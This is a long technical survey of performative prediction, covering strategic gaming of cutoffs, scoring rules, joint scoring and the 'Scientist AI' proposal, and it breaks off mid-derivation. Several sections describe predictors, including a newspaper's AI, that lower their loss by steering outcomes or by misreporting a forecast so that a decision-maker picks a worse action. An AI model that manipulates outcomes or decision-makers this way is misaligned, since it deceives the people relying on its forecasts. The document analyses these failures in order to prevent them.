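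A small shift in scores can still cause many wrong decisions. Suppose that applicants are qualified exactly when their original score is at least 0.60, so the 0.60 cutoff makes no errors in the test. After deployment, 20% of all applicants raise their scores just to the cutoff without becoming qualified, and the error rate rises from 0 to 20%. These applicants raise their scores by 0.1 on average, so W1 from the passive distribution is 0.02. The limit found earlier for losses with a cutoff, √(2M × W1), is √(2 × 1 × 0.02) = 0.2, which equals the actual increase. For a given W1, people produce the most errors possible when they move no further than necessary to reach the cutoff.

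### When many people reach their limit together

Suppose that 30% of applicants have a score of exactly 0.5. With a reach of 0.2, they can just meet a cutoff of 0.7. If the lender raises the cutoff to 0.7001, they all stay at 0.5 instead. W1 is then at least 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which is 600 times the change in the cutoff. A change one tenth as large would have the same effect and give a ratio of 6,000. Smaller changes raise the ratio without limit, so no finite ε works.

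Many real scores are whole numbers, so some people always have the same score. If cutoffs are also whole numbers, a cutoff can't change by less than one point, so some finite ε exists, though it may be too large to be useful.

The jump can disappear if applicants differ in reach. Suppose the reach of those 30% varies uniformly between 0.1 and 0.3. At a cutoff of 0.7, half of them move. If the cutoff rises by a small δ, a further fraction 1.5δ of all applicants give up, and each falls back by 0.2. The remaining movers go δ further. This group then contributes about 0.3δ + 0.15δ = 0.45δ to W1.

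Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, give an example that breaks the assumption even though no two people share a score. Scores are uniform on [0, 1], acceptance is worth 1, and moving from x to y costs |x² − y²|. Reaching a cutoff of 1 from a score of x costs 1 − x², so everyone can afford it. At a cutoff of 1 + δ, everyone who scores below √(2δ + δ²) gives up:

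| Rise in the cutoff above 1 | Share who give up | W1 | W1 ÷ rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 14% | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4% | 0.014 | 141 |
| 0.000001 | 0.14% | 0.0014 | 1,414 |

The ratio grows without limit as the rise shrinks, because x² is almost flat near zero. The 10% of people who score between 0 and 0.1 all face a cost between 0.99 and 1, so a tiny rise makes many of them give up at once. The costs of reaching the cutoff must therefore not bunch together, even if the distribution of scores is smooth. The paper states the example for cutoffs between 0 and 1, but the failure occurs only just above 1, because everyone is willing to move to any lower cutoff.

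### A finite ε without a stable cutoff

Even when ε is finite, a lender that retrains may never settle on a cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if some people game the rule and others never respond, retraining has no stable point, however small either group is.

An invented example shows why. Applicants' scores are uniform on [0, 1], and each applicant's chance of being qualified equals their original score, so the best cutoff without gaming is 0.50. Ninety per cent of applicants game the cutoff with a reach of 0.2 and the other 10% ignore it, so ε is 0.36. After each round, the lender resets the cutoff to the multiple of 0.01 that would have made the fewest errors on the latest data.

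1. At a cutoff of 0.50, a crowd of applicants who started between 0.30 and 0.50 sits exactly at the cutoff. Only 40% of them are qualified, so the lender raises the cutoff to 0.51 to reject them.
2. The crowd follows to 0.51, and the lender raises the cutoff again. This continues up to 0.60.
3. At 0.60, the crowd started between 0.40 and 0.60, and half of it is qualified, so the lender no longer gains by rejecting it. The only people left just below the cutoff are those who never respond, and the ones above 0.50 are more likely than not to be qualified. The lender lowers the cutoff to 0.50 to accept them, and the cycle begins again.

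If everyone gamed the rule, nobody would be left just below 0.60, and that cutoff would be stable. In a simulation with 100,000 people, Jagadeesan and colleagues found large oscillations even when almost everyone gamed the rule.

The retraining theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires a strongly convex loss and the lender here uses zero-one loss, which counts errors. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable model exists for any finite ε, even one too large for retraining to converge, if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters come from a closed, bounded, convex set. Zero-one loss is neither convex nor continuous, so that result doesn't apply either. The feedback gap can therefore be limited for a smooth loss even when a lender that retrains on error counts keeps cycling without reaching a stable model.

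### People who misjudge the cutoff

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person responds as if the cutoff were θ + ξ instead of its real value θ. The error ξ is drawn separately for each person from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Some people therefore overshoot the real cutoff, and others make an effort but fall short. People may make these errors because they misunderstand the rule or have limited control over their features.

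If the lender raises the cutoff by δ, the cutoffs that people perceive also shift by δ on average. Two normal distributions with the same σ and means δ apart have a total variation distance (TV) of at most δ/(2σ). Anyone who perceives the same cutoff in both cases behaves the same way, so the responses differ by no more than that. In the example with a reach of r, two responses by the same person are never more than r apart, and so

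W1 ≤ r · δ/(2σ).

With r = 0.2 and σ = 0.05, ε is at most 2. This bound is looser than the 0.4 for uniform scores, but it holds for any distribution of scores. If 30% of people share a score of 0.5, raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.7001 makes about 0.08% of them give up. But the bound depends heavily on σ, and rises to 20 at σ = 0.005.

The noise also spreads people out around the cutoff, which restores a form of stability. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when responses are noisy, there is a locally stable rule, meaning one that the lender cannot improve, to a first approximation, by changing it slightly. This holds even if some people never respond, provided the original data are smooth.

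Evidence from credit scores and restaurant ratings suggests that people trying to reach a cutoff do not hit it exactly. If everyone could, scores would spike at the cutoff, with a gap below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to a 2003 dataset of FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, yet the distribution looks continuous there. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump where the site rounds up to the next half star.

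This evidence is stronger against perfect gaming than it is for noisy response. The scores would also look smooth if few people gamed them, or if lenders used different cutoffs, as the paper acknowledges. People may also respond by changing when they apply. *Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) found that borrowers are more likely to buy a house after their score crosses a cutoff, so applicants' scores could bunch above a cutoff even if scores in the whole population don't.

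How people respond to a passing mark can depend on who controls the score. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found that scores on New York's high school exit exams were systematically manipulated around the passing marks when schools graded their own students. Teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs, according to the abstract in the University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016). The jumps at the cutoffs disappeared after grading reforms. Students still wanted to pass, but they could not aim at an exact mark as their teachers had.

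Loan officers can also aim precisely at a cutoff. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* describes officers whose pay depended on loan volume. They repeatedly rescored an application to get it over the cutoff, and did so again when the cutoff changed. For people like these, σ is close to zero.

The best experimental evidence comes from Kenya. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that tracked how they used their phones. In some weeks, users could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. People who saw the exact formula tended to change their behaviour in ways that raised the prediction, though the size of the change varied widely. Those who had not seen the formula often did things that lowered it.

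But people's mistakes may not average to zero. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people in the United States to divide ten hours of preparation among parts of a college application, and showed them how much each part counted. When there were two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 participants found the best division, compared with 5 of 24 for two unequal parts and 1 of 24 for four unequal parts. Most of those who missed the best division spent too little time on the part that counted most. The task was hypothetical and had no cutoff, so it doesn't measure σ, but errors mostly in one direction don't fit the model's assumption of zero-mean noise.

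A lender that misjudges how people respond can make its decisions worse. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that shifting a linear rule to allow for gaming can restore the error it would have without gaming. In the example where the chance of being qualified equals the score, a lender facing a reach of 0.2 would raise its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7. If nobody then gamed the rule, the lender would turn away the 20% of applicants who score between 0.5 and 0.7, most of whom are qualified. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this over-defence in *Beyond Rational Illusion*. They call the opposite mistake, when people move further than the lender expected, under-defence.

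Lv and colleagues trained classifiers to expect perfect best responses, then tested them on simulated people with psychological biases. On all six datasets, accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points lower than with perfectly rational people. A classifier trained to expect the biases did much better, but the simulation used the same kinds of bias that the researchers had built into their method. One of these is loss aversion, which by default gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. If people in the uniform example gave the cost of moving 2.25 times as much weight, their reach would fall from 0.2 to about 0.09, and ε from 0.4 to about 0.18.

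### Where the assumption holds

The assumption works best when people gain a little from every improvement in their score. A bank that sets interest rates by forecast risk creates this kind of incentive. In the credit simulation, an applicant with feature x and model weight θ chose x′ to maximise the benefit minus the cost,

−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

Setting the slope to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. Changing the model's weight from θ to θ′ therefore moves everyone by ε|θ − θ′|, whatever their original score. People who share a score still move together, but a small change in the weight moves them only slightly.

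Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, calls strategic classification with quadratic costs a prominent example satisfying the sensitivity assumption. The assumption does hold for this gradual benefit, but quadratic costs alone do not guarantee it when the rule has a cutoff. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) uses squared distance as the cost, and its applicants still stay put or move exactly to the threshold. If moving a distance d costs 25d² and acceptance is worth 1, the reach is again 0.2, and 30% of people sharing one score would cause the same jump as before. With a cutoff, the limit 2rM also requires smooth scores.

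Quadratic costs help more when the rule combines several features. Suppose two features cost the same to change and have weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that if costs rise in proportion to distance, people put all their effort into the feature that raises their score at the lowest cost, which here is the first. If the lender swaps the weights, everyone who games the rule switches to the second. Someone who needs 0.1 more points changes one feature by about 0.2, so the two responses are about 0.28 apart. Swapping weights of 0.501 and 0.499 would move the response just as far. With quadratic costs, people divide their effort between the features according to the weights, so a small change in the weights shifts that effort only slightly.

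Björkegren and colleagues assumed quadratic costs and estimated how much each behaviour responds to payment. Each cent offered per text message raised the number sent by about 24.5 a week. Each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called in those hours by only 0.5. These slopes are close to what an evaluator needs for κ, and they show why a predictor's choice of features matters. But fitting straight lines doesn't test whether the true responses are straight, and most of the payments had no cutoff.

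The estimates were still useful for prediction. When participants learned the formula, the performance of standard models fell by an average of 23%, while that of models that allowed for the estimated costs of manipulation fell by about 8%.

### Groups that act together

Independent errors smooth a population's response because they average out over many people, but an error or decision that everyone shares doesn't average out. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a score of 0.5, belong to one online forum, and decide together each week whether to raise their scores to a cutoff of about 0.7. If a tiny change in the cutoff alters their decision, the score distribution shifts by a W1 distance of about 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Uncertainty about the forum's decision may smooth the forecast of its response, but the lender will still see either all of these applicants move or none of them.

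Ebrahimi and colleagues mention Uber drivers who coordinated when they logged on and off to influence the company's surge pricing. Researchers call such efforts algorithmic collective action, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes as coordinated behaviour by users to steer a model towards a shared goal. The same paper notes the old obstacle that members may leave the work to others and still enjoy the result.

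In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), a firm trains its model on a mixture of ordinary data and data that organised groups have edited. If a group supplies a share α of the records and can move each by at most D, it adds at most αD to W1. An evaluator can add αD to the limit for everyone else, so the combined limit is a line that starts above zero, like the one used earlier for market orders. αD may be small enough for the combined limit to be useful, but it doesn't shrink when the lender makes a smaller change.

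A group's success depends on more than its size. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly. In some experiments, large errors cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%, and a group twice as large but with four times as much noise did worse than the smaller one. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives limits on success when several groups act at once. These limits depend on the groups' sizes and on how well their goals agree, and each group can compute its own limit knowing only part of the others' plans. Both papers' results concern whether a group gets the classifications it wants, so they cannot replace a limit on W1.

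### Adversaries and new tactics

Most applicants want a loan and don't care whether the lender's forecasts are accurate, so some of their changes make the forecasts worse and others make them better. An adversary can choose every change to make the forecasts worse. If the loss is absolute error, the feedback gap can then equal its upper bound, L × W1.

Finding a κ or ε that covers adversaries is harder. Perdomo and colleagues note that fraudsters adapt their transactions to the detection system in use. Suppose a detector catches 30% of fraud attempts that use stolen cards and 31% of those that use invented identities. If a small update reverses these rates, and fraudsters test the detector often enough to notice, they may all switch from stolen cards to invented identities. The transactions would then look completely different after a tiny change in the model, and no one could have predicted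 this from a slope measured on ordinary customers.

Adversaries can also concentrate the damage on one group of people. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) compares collective action with paid fake reviews and with attacks that alter a small part of the data to change a model's results for one group. The average shift can be small even when the shift for that group is large, so an evaluator who cares about the group has to bound its shift separately.

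Even without adversaries, gaming can become cheaper. In the uniform example with a cutoff of 0.60, suppose that someone finds a trick that halves the cost of raising a score, and everyone learns it:

| | Before the trick | After the trick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per unit, c | 5 | 2.5 |
| Reach, r | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| ε | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Applicants who game their way to acceptance | 20% | 40% |
| W1 from the passive distribution | 0.02 | 0.08 |

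The total shift quadruples because twice as many people move twice as far on average. An estimate of ε made before the trick would then be half the true value, however much data went into it.

Methods for gaming a decision rule spread easily. Björkegren and colleagues report that a quick search found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They expected people to find easier methods over time, so they used focus groups to identify the most effective ones and had participants discuss these when they joined the study. This makes the estimated costs of gaming the rule more realistic, but it can't account for methods nobody has thought of yet.

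### Gaming and real improvement

Some people raise their scores by gaming the predictor, and others by improving, as when a borrower pays off debts or a student learns the material. Both responses change the features, but usually only improvement changes the outcome that the predictor forecasts.

Suppose a college forecasts a student's first-year mark as half the entrance test score, and the forecast is correct for two applicants. Both then raise their test scores by 10 points, so their forecasts rise by 5. One studied, and her mark also rises by 5, but the other memorised leaked questions, and his mark stays the same.

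| | Change in test score | Change in mark | Total movement | Limit on the change in error | Actual change in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studied | 10 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Memorised answers | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The limit here is L × W1, with L = 1 and distance equal to the change in score plus the change in mark. This limit is larger for the student whose forecast stays correct, because W1 measures how far features and outcomes move but not whether the outcomes change as predicted from the features. An evaluator who wants a tighter limit has to estimate how much of the response is real improvement.

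That share depends on how much effort each response takes and how far people are from the cutoff. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), attempts to improve and attempts to game the rule can both fail. When improvement takes little effort, people further from the cutoff choose it, while people close to the cutoff choose gaming, which is likely to succeed there. When improvement takes a lot of effort, everyone who responds games the rule.

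Audits can also change how people respond. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), people choose between doing nothing, making an honest effort, and gaming. Gaming beats honest effort when it saves more than the expected loss from an audit. Suppose acceptance is worth 1, honest effort costs 0.6, gaming costs 0.2, and getting caught costs 1. Gaming saves 0.4, so people prefer it to honest effort only if the chance of an audit is below 40%. Raising that chance from 39% to 41% would switch everyone with these costs from gaming to honest effort. Their scores could stay exactly at the cutoff while their true outcomes changed sharply, so monitoring only the scores would not reveal the change.

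Later outcomes can help identify gaming. In the study of loan officers, loans whose applications took more attempts to pass the cutoff were more likely to default, which suggests that the extra attempts improved the applications more than the borrowers' finances.

But a change in a score alone can also affect later outcomes. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used a 14-day rule that determines whether a credit inquiry counts separately. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Over two years, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks but did not change among those with clean records. In the New York exams, Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. The students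 knew no more than before, but their outcomes changed because other people acted on the score.

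## When the predictor gains by moving the outcome

People who game a lender's cutoff gain by changing the lender's decision. A predictor can also gain, in the limited sense that its loss falls, if its forecasts make outcomes easier to predict. The small-feedback bound limits how far outcomes move, but it is the same whether the movement helps people or harms them. This matters even if the predictor has no goals of its own, because developers who keep whichever model has the lowest loss in use may keep the one that moves outcomes the most.

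### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error and log loss are both strictly proper, with lower scores being better. If the true probability of "yes" is p and the forecast is q, the expected squared error is

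(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecast's inaccuracy, which is zero when q = p. The second is the variance of the outcome, which remains even if the forecast is perfect. If forecasters can't affect p, they can only reduce the first term, so they do best by reporting honestly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed this in 1956, when he required that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

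A forecast that changes p also changes the variance, which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster can therefore lower the expected error by making the outcome more certain, even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem, because a correct forecast always gets its best expected score at 0% or 100%.

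Suppose a popular website announces a probability q that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back likely winners, so the announcement makes the true probability

p = 0.5 + κ(q − 0.5).

An announcement of 50% leaves the chance at 50%. The action is the distance between the announcement and 50%, and κ is the elasticity constant, since W1 for a yes-or-no outcome is the change in the probability of "yes". The inaccuracy is (1 − κ)²(q − 0.5)² and the variance is 0.25 − κ²(q − 0.5)². Adding them gives the expected squared error:

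0.25 + (1 − 2κ)(q − 0.5)².

If κ is below 1/2, the second term is positive and the honest report of 50% is best. At 1/2, every report has the same expected error. Above 1/2, the error falls as the report moves away from 50%, so the best report is 0% or 100%. At κ = 0.6, announcing 100% makes the true probability 80%. That forecast is 20 points too high, but its expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the honest report.

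On old campaigns, which nobody had forecast, always forecasting 100% would have an expected error of 0.5, against 0.25 for the honest forecast of 50%. But if the website tried both forecasts on live campaigns and kept the one with the lower error, it would choose 100%. The small-feedback bound holds throughout. For a forecast of 100%, L is 1, so the expected error on live campaigns can differ from that on old ones by at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and it is lower by exactly 0.3.

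The direction of the response matters as much as its size. If people avoided likely winners, as drivers avoid a road where heavy traffic is forecast, the true probability would be 0.5 − κ(q − 0.5). The expected error would then be 0.25 + (1 + 2κ)(q − 0.5)², and an honest forecast would minimize it for every κ. The elasticity assumption is the same in both cases.

### Self-consistent forecasts

A forecast is self-consistent if it is correct given the effect of announcing it. In the crowdfunding example, 50% is self-consistent for every κ, even when another forecast has a lower expected error.

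Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public prediction can come true even though it influences the outcome. The argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, assumes only that the outcome always lies between 0 and 1 and responds continuously to the forecast. Let R(q) be the outcome that follows a forecast of q. The difference R(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1. Since it changes continuously, it must be zero for some q, and that forecast comes true. With several outcomes, the argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

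Without continuity, a correct forecast may not exist. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave of Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. No forecast is therefore correct, because a wave never follows a forecast above 50% and always follows one of 50% or less. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

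The continuity argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but there may be several. A limit κ on the response rules out more than one if κ is below 1. Suppose two different forecasts, q and q′, were both self-consistent. Their outcomes would differ by exactly |q − q′|, but the limit allows a difference of at most κ|q − q′|, which is smaller. This argument requires the limit to hold between any two announcements, as it does for sensitivity ε, not only between an announcement and none.

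The thresholds at 1/2 and 1 therefore concern different things. In the last row below, we assume that the probability stays at 0% or 100% when the formula gives a value outside that range.

| κ in the crowdfunding example | Self-consistent forecasts | Reports with the lowest expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | All | 0% and 100% |
| 1.5 | 0%, 50% and 100% | 0% and 100% |

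At κ = 0.6, exactly one forecast is self-consistent, and repeatedly updating the forecast to the latest true probability would lead to it. But a predictor selected for low error once deployed would give a different forecast.

The choice between self-consistent forecasts can matter a great deal. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Under the example's formula, the report with the best score is the one most likely to ruin the bank. Forecasting a run as certain makes it 94.6% likely and lowers the expected error to 0.054, while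 no report below 50% gets it under about 0.078.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of values instead of a single one. The set is never empty, and it reduces to the usual single forecast when the announcement has no effect. The construction relies on monotonicity rather than the continuity used in the Brouwer argument. But proper scoring rules for set-valued forecasts are hard to design.

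### How far honest and best reports differ

The threshold at κ = 1/2 depends on the self-consistent forecast being exactly 50%, where the variance peaks and a small change in p barely affects it. At any other self-consistent forecast, a small shift towards the nearer extreme lowers the variance roughly in proportion to the shift. The biased coin from earlier has a response of only 0.2 and a self-consistent forecast of 75%, yet a forecast of 83% has a lower expected error than one of 75%.

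Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. For any strictly proper rule, they construct a response with a limit below 1 whose only self-consistent forecast is not the best report. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that a best report strictly between 0% and 100% is self-consistent is zero.

They also limit how far the best report can be from the true probability. For squared error on a yes-or-no question, the gap is at most κ times the report's distance from 50%. For the coin this limit is 0.2 × 33.3 = 6.7 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between the report of 83.3% and the true probability of 76.7%. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10, and the limits based on κ alone were usually loose.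 These are toy models, so they give little idea of how large the errors would be in practice.

A different scoring rule can reduce the error. Let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast when the true probability is p, where higher scores are now better. The error of the best report is at most κ times the ratio of G's slope to its curvature. An exponential G can make that ratio as small as desired. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can therefore bring the best report as close to the true probability as they like, if they know a limit on the response.

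Such a rule makes the stakes extremely uneven. An expert might lose millions of dollars for a small misreport near 67% but only a few cents for the same misreport near 50%. A model trained with it might be much less accurate where the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes vary exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all responses within a given limit. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier added audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

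### Forecasts for each possible action

A decision-maker can ask what would happen under each possible action, rather than what will happen. In the Covid example, the forecaster would report a wave without distancing and no wave with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the policymakers do next. Boeken and colleagues call this kind of prediction target forecast-invariant, because the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, which is now given. They prove that if one knows only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

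The forecaster can still influence which action people take. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a project succeeds with probability 50% under action A and 25% under action B, and the decision-maker takes the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for A, the decision-maker chooses B, the expected error falls to 0.19, and nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried.

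Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule that rewards accuracy can guarantee correct reports, even when the target is forecast-invariant. They offer two ways around this result, both of which require more than a forecast and a single outcome.

One solution rewards the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker. A small additional reward for accuracy, too small to make a worse action worthwhile, then encourages a correct forecast for the action taken. In the example, the forecaster could receive 1 for a success, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecaster then receives 0.65 on average, and one that lies about A receives about 0.41. The decision-maker must be able to state their goals numerically and know a minimum difference in value between actions.

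The other solution removes the variance from the score. If n outcomes follow the same forecast q, and a share p̂ of them are "yes", the decision-maker can score the forecast by

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

This expression averages exactly (q − p)². In the crowdfunding example with κ below 1, that is (1 − κ)²(q − 0.5)², so 50% is the only best report, even when κ is above 1/2. This method needs at least two outcomes for each action that occurs, which is feasible for hospital readmissions but not for a single election. It also does not penalize a harmful forecast that is self-consistent. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get a perfect score of zero.

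### Scoring predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to move the outcome by using at least two predictors and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If the decision-maker switches to an action with more predictable results, the accuracy of every accurate predictor rises by the same amount, so the gains cancel in their scores.

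Suppose two predictors both report 20% for action A, whose true chance of success is 50%, and correctly report 25% for B. The decision-maker chooses B, and both predictors score zero. Either predictor could do better by reporting 50% for A. If the decision-maker uses the highest forecast for each action, it then chooses A. The other predictor's forecast for A is 30 points too low, which adds 0.09 to its expected squared error, so the accurate predictor scores 0.09 and the other −0.09. The shared misreport is therefore not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all predictors forecast it correctly. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

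In Hudson's experiments, small models forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and training was designed to reward them for influencing which action was chosen. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the benefit to the decision-maker levelled off early. With zero-sum training, overall accuracy and the benefit to the decision-maker both kept improving, and it also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

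The main theorems assume that all predictors have access to the same true probabilities. If one predictor has no information and always forecasts 50%, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so that error no longer cancels the other predictor's gain from an action whose outcome is easier to predict. A decision-maker who averages the two forecasts would then be misled by the original lie, because reporting 20% for A lowers A's average to 35%, below B's 37.5%. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) also applies joint scoring to deciding what to forecast. One predictor proposes a division of the possible outcomes and a forecast for it. The other can either give its own forecast for the same division or propose a finer one, which both then forecast.

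### Training on fixed data

These scoring methods are all meant to make honesty the best strategy for a predictor that pursues a high score. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead try to avoid producing a predictor that pursues any goal. Their proposal, Scientist AI, trains a predictor to estimate the probabilities that follow from broad starting assumptions and a fixed set of data.

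That training never uses the consequences of the predictor's forecasts. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor for what happened after people used it, or choose between saved versions by comparing their errors in use. This rules out the website's live comparison of forecasts of 50% and 100%. Developers may later add the observed effects of forecasts to the data for a new training run, as ordinary facts.

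The predictor still has to be able to forecast its own effects. Bengio and colleagues do this by treating an announcement as an intervention. The predictor estimates how probable an outcome would be if somebody set the announced forecast to q, for any q. In the crowdfunding example with κ = 0.6, the estimated probability is 80% when the announcement is 100%, so 100% isn't self-consistent. An announcement of 50% is self-consistent because the estimated probability is then also 50%.

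Ordinary program code around the predictor then selects the forecast to publish. It checks which forecasts would stay correct once announced, and if there are several, it chooses by explicit rules that people can audit. For the bank, a rule could pick the forecast with the lowest chance of a run, which is 10%. If no forecast would stay correct, the code can publish the one that comes closest to doing so.

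The code can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set threshold. If the chance of a run would be 8% without an announcement, publishing the 10% forecast raises the log-odds by about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the newspaper would withhold the forecast.

Removing consequences from training may not stop a predictor from steering outcomes. Hudson notes that a model trained only on historical data might still start choosing forecasts for their effects once it can influence outcomes. Competition between companies could also favour predictors that steer, since they appear more accurate. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting predictors in this way within a training run, and they address the concern that a model might generalise to steering with a theorem about how rarely training produces a dangerous predictor.

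The theorem groups all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

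The proof is short, assuming C exists. Showing that C × R is small is harder, and the paper argues for this but doesn't measure it. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each through 100 replies that a safety check wrongly accepts. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

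That number is of little use for judging a real system, because mistakes in one model are rarely independent. A single false belief that a certain kind of reply is harmless could cause all 10,000 at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

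The argument also doesn't cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, from deliberate misuse, or from interactions between several such predictors. It assumes that the data are good enough for an ideal predictor to identify the relevant dangers, and that the risks from many individually acceptable forecasts don't add up to an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data processing must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm or report any experiments.

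### Influence without an incentive

Even if training on fixed data removes every incentive to steer outcomes, it leaves κ unchanged. The predictor for road A forecast the average of old travel times. Nobody had selected it for its effects, yet its expected loss tripled when commuters acted on its forecast. A forecast of a bank run, made with no intent to influence depositors, can likewise help cause the run.

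A small κ protects people in a different way, by limiting how much any forecast can shift the outcome, however it was produced. If κ is 0.02 in the crowdfunding example, no announcement can change a campaign's chances by more than one percentage point. The predictor can still have an incentive to move the outcome, as it does for the coin at any positive κ, but acting on it has little effect.

That protection depends on κ holding for the forecasts the predictor will make. Suppose people ignore forecasts between 40% and 60% but rush to back any campaign with a forecast above 95%. A website that had published only forecasts between 40% and 60% would measure a κ of zero. Selecting a predictor for low error in use would then favor one that makes forecasts above 95%, which the website had never tried.

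## Repeated deployment and wide adoption

The one-step bound compares two scenarios with the same history, a condition that holds only on the first morning after launch. After that, the app bases its forecasts on travel times it has already changed, so the effects can build up from day to day. How much they build up depends mainly on how much of each day's shift carries over to the next.

### How shifts accumulate

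The state is the part of the history that determines the chances of the next outcome. For a house-price index, it might be this month's value. Let D_t be the W1 distance between the distributions of states in the passive and deployed worlds at step t. At launch, D_0 = 0.

To get from D_t to D_{t+1}, imagine a third world that has the deployed world's history up to step t, but where nobody acts on the next forecast. By the triangle inequality, D_{t+1} is at most the sum of two distances:

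1. From the deployed world to the third world. They have the same history and differ only in the latest action, so the elasticity assumption limits this distance to the average of κ(H) · ‖π(H)‖ over deployed histories. Let s be the largest value this average takes at any step.
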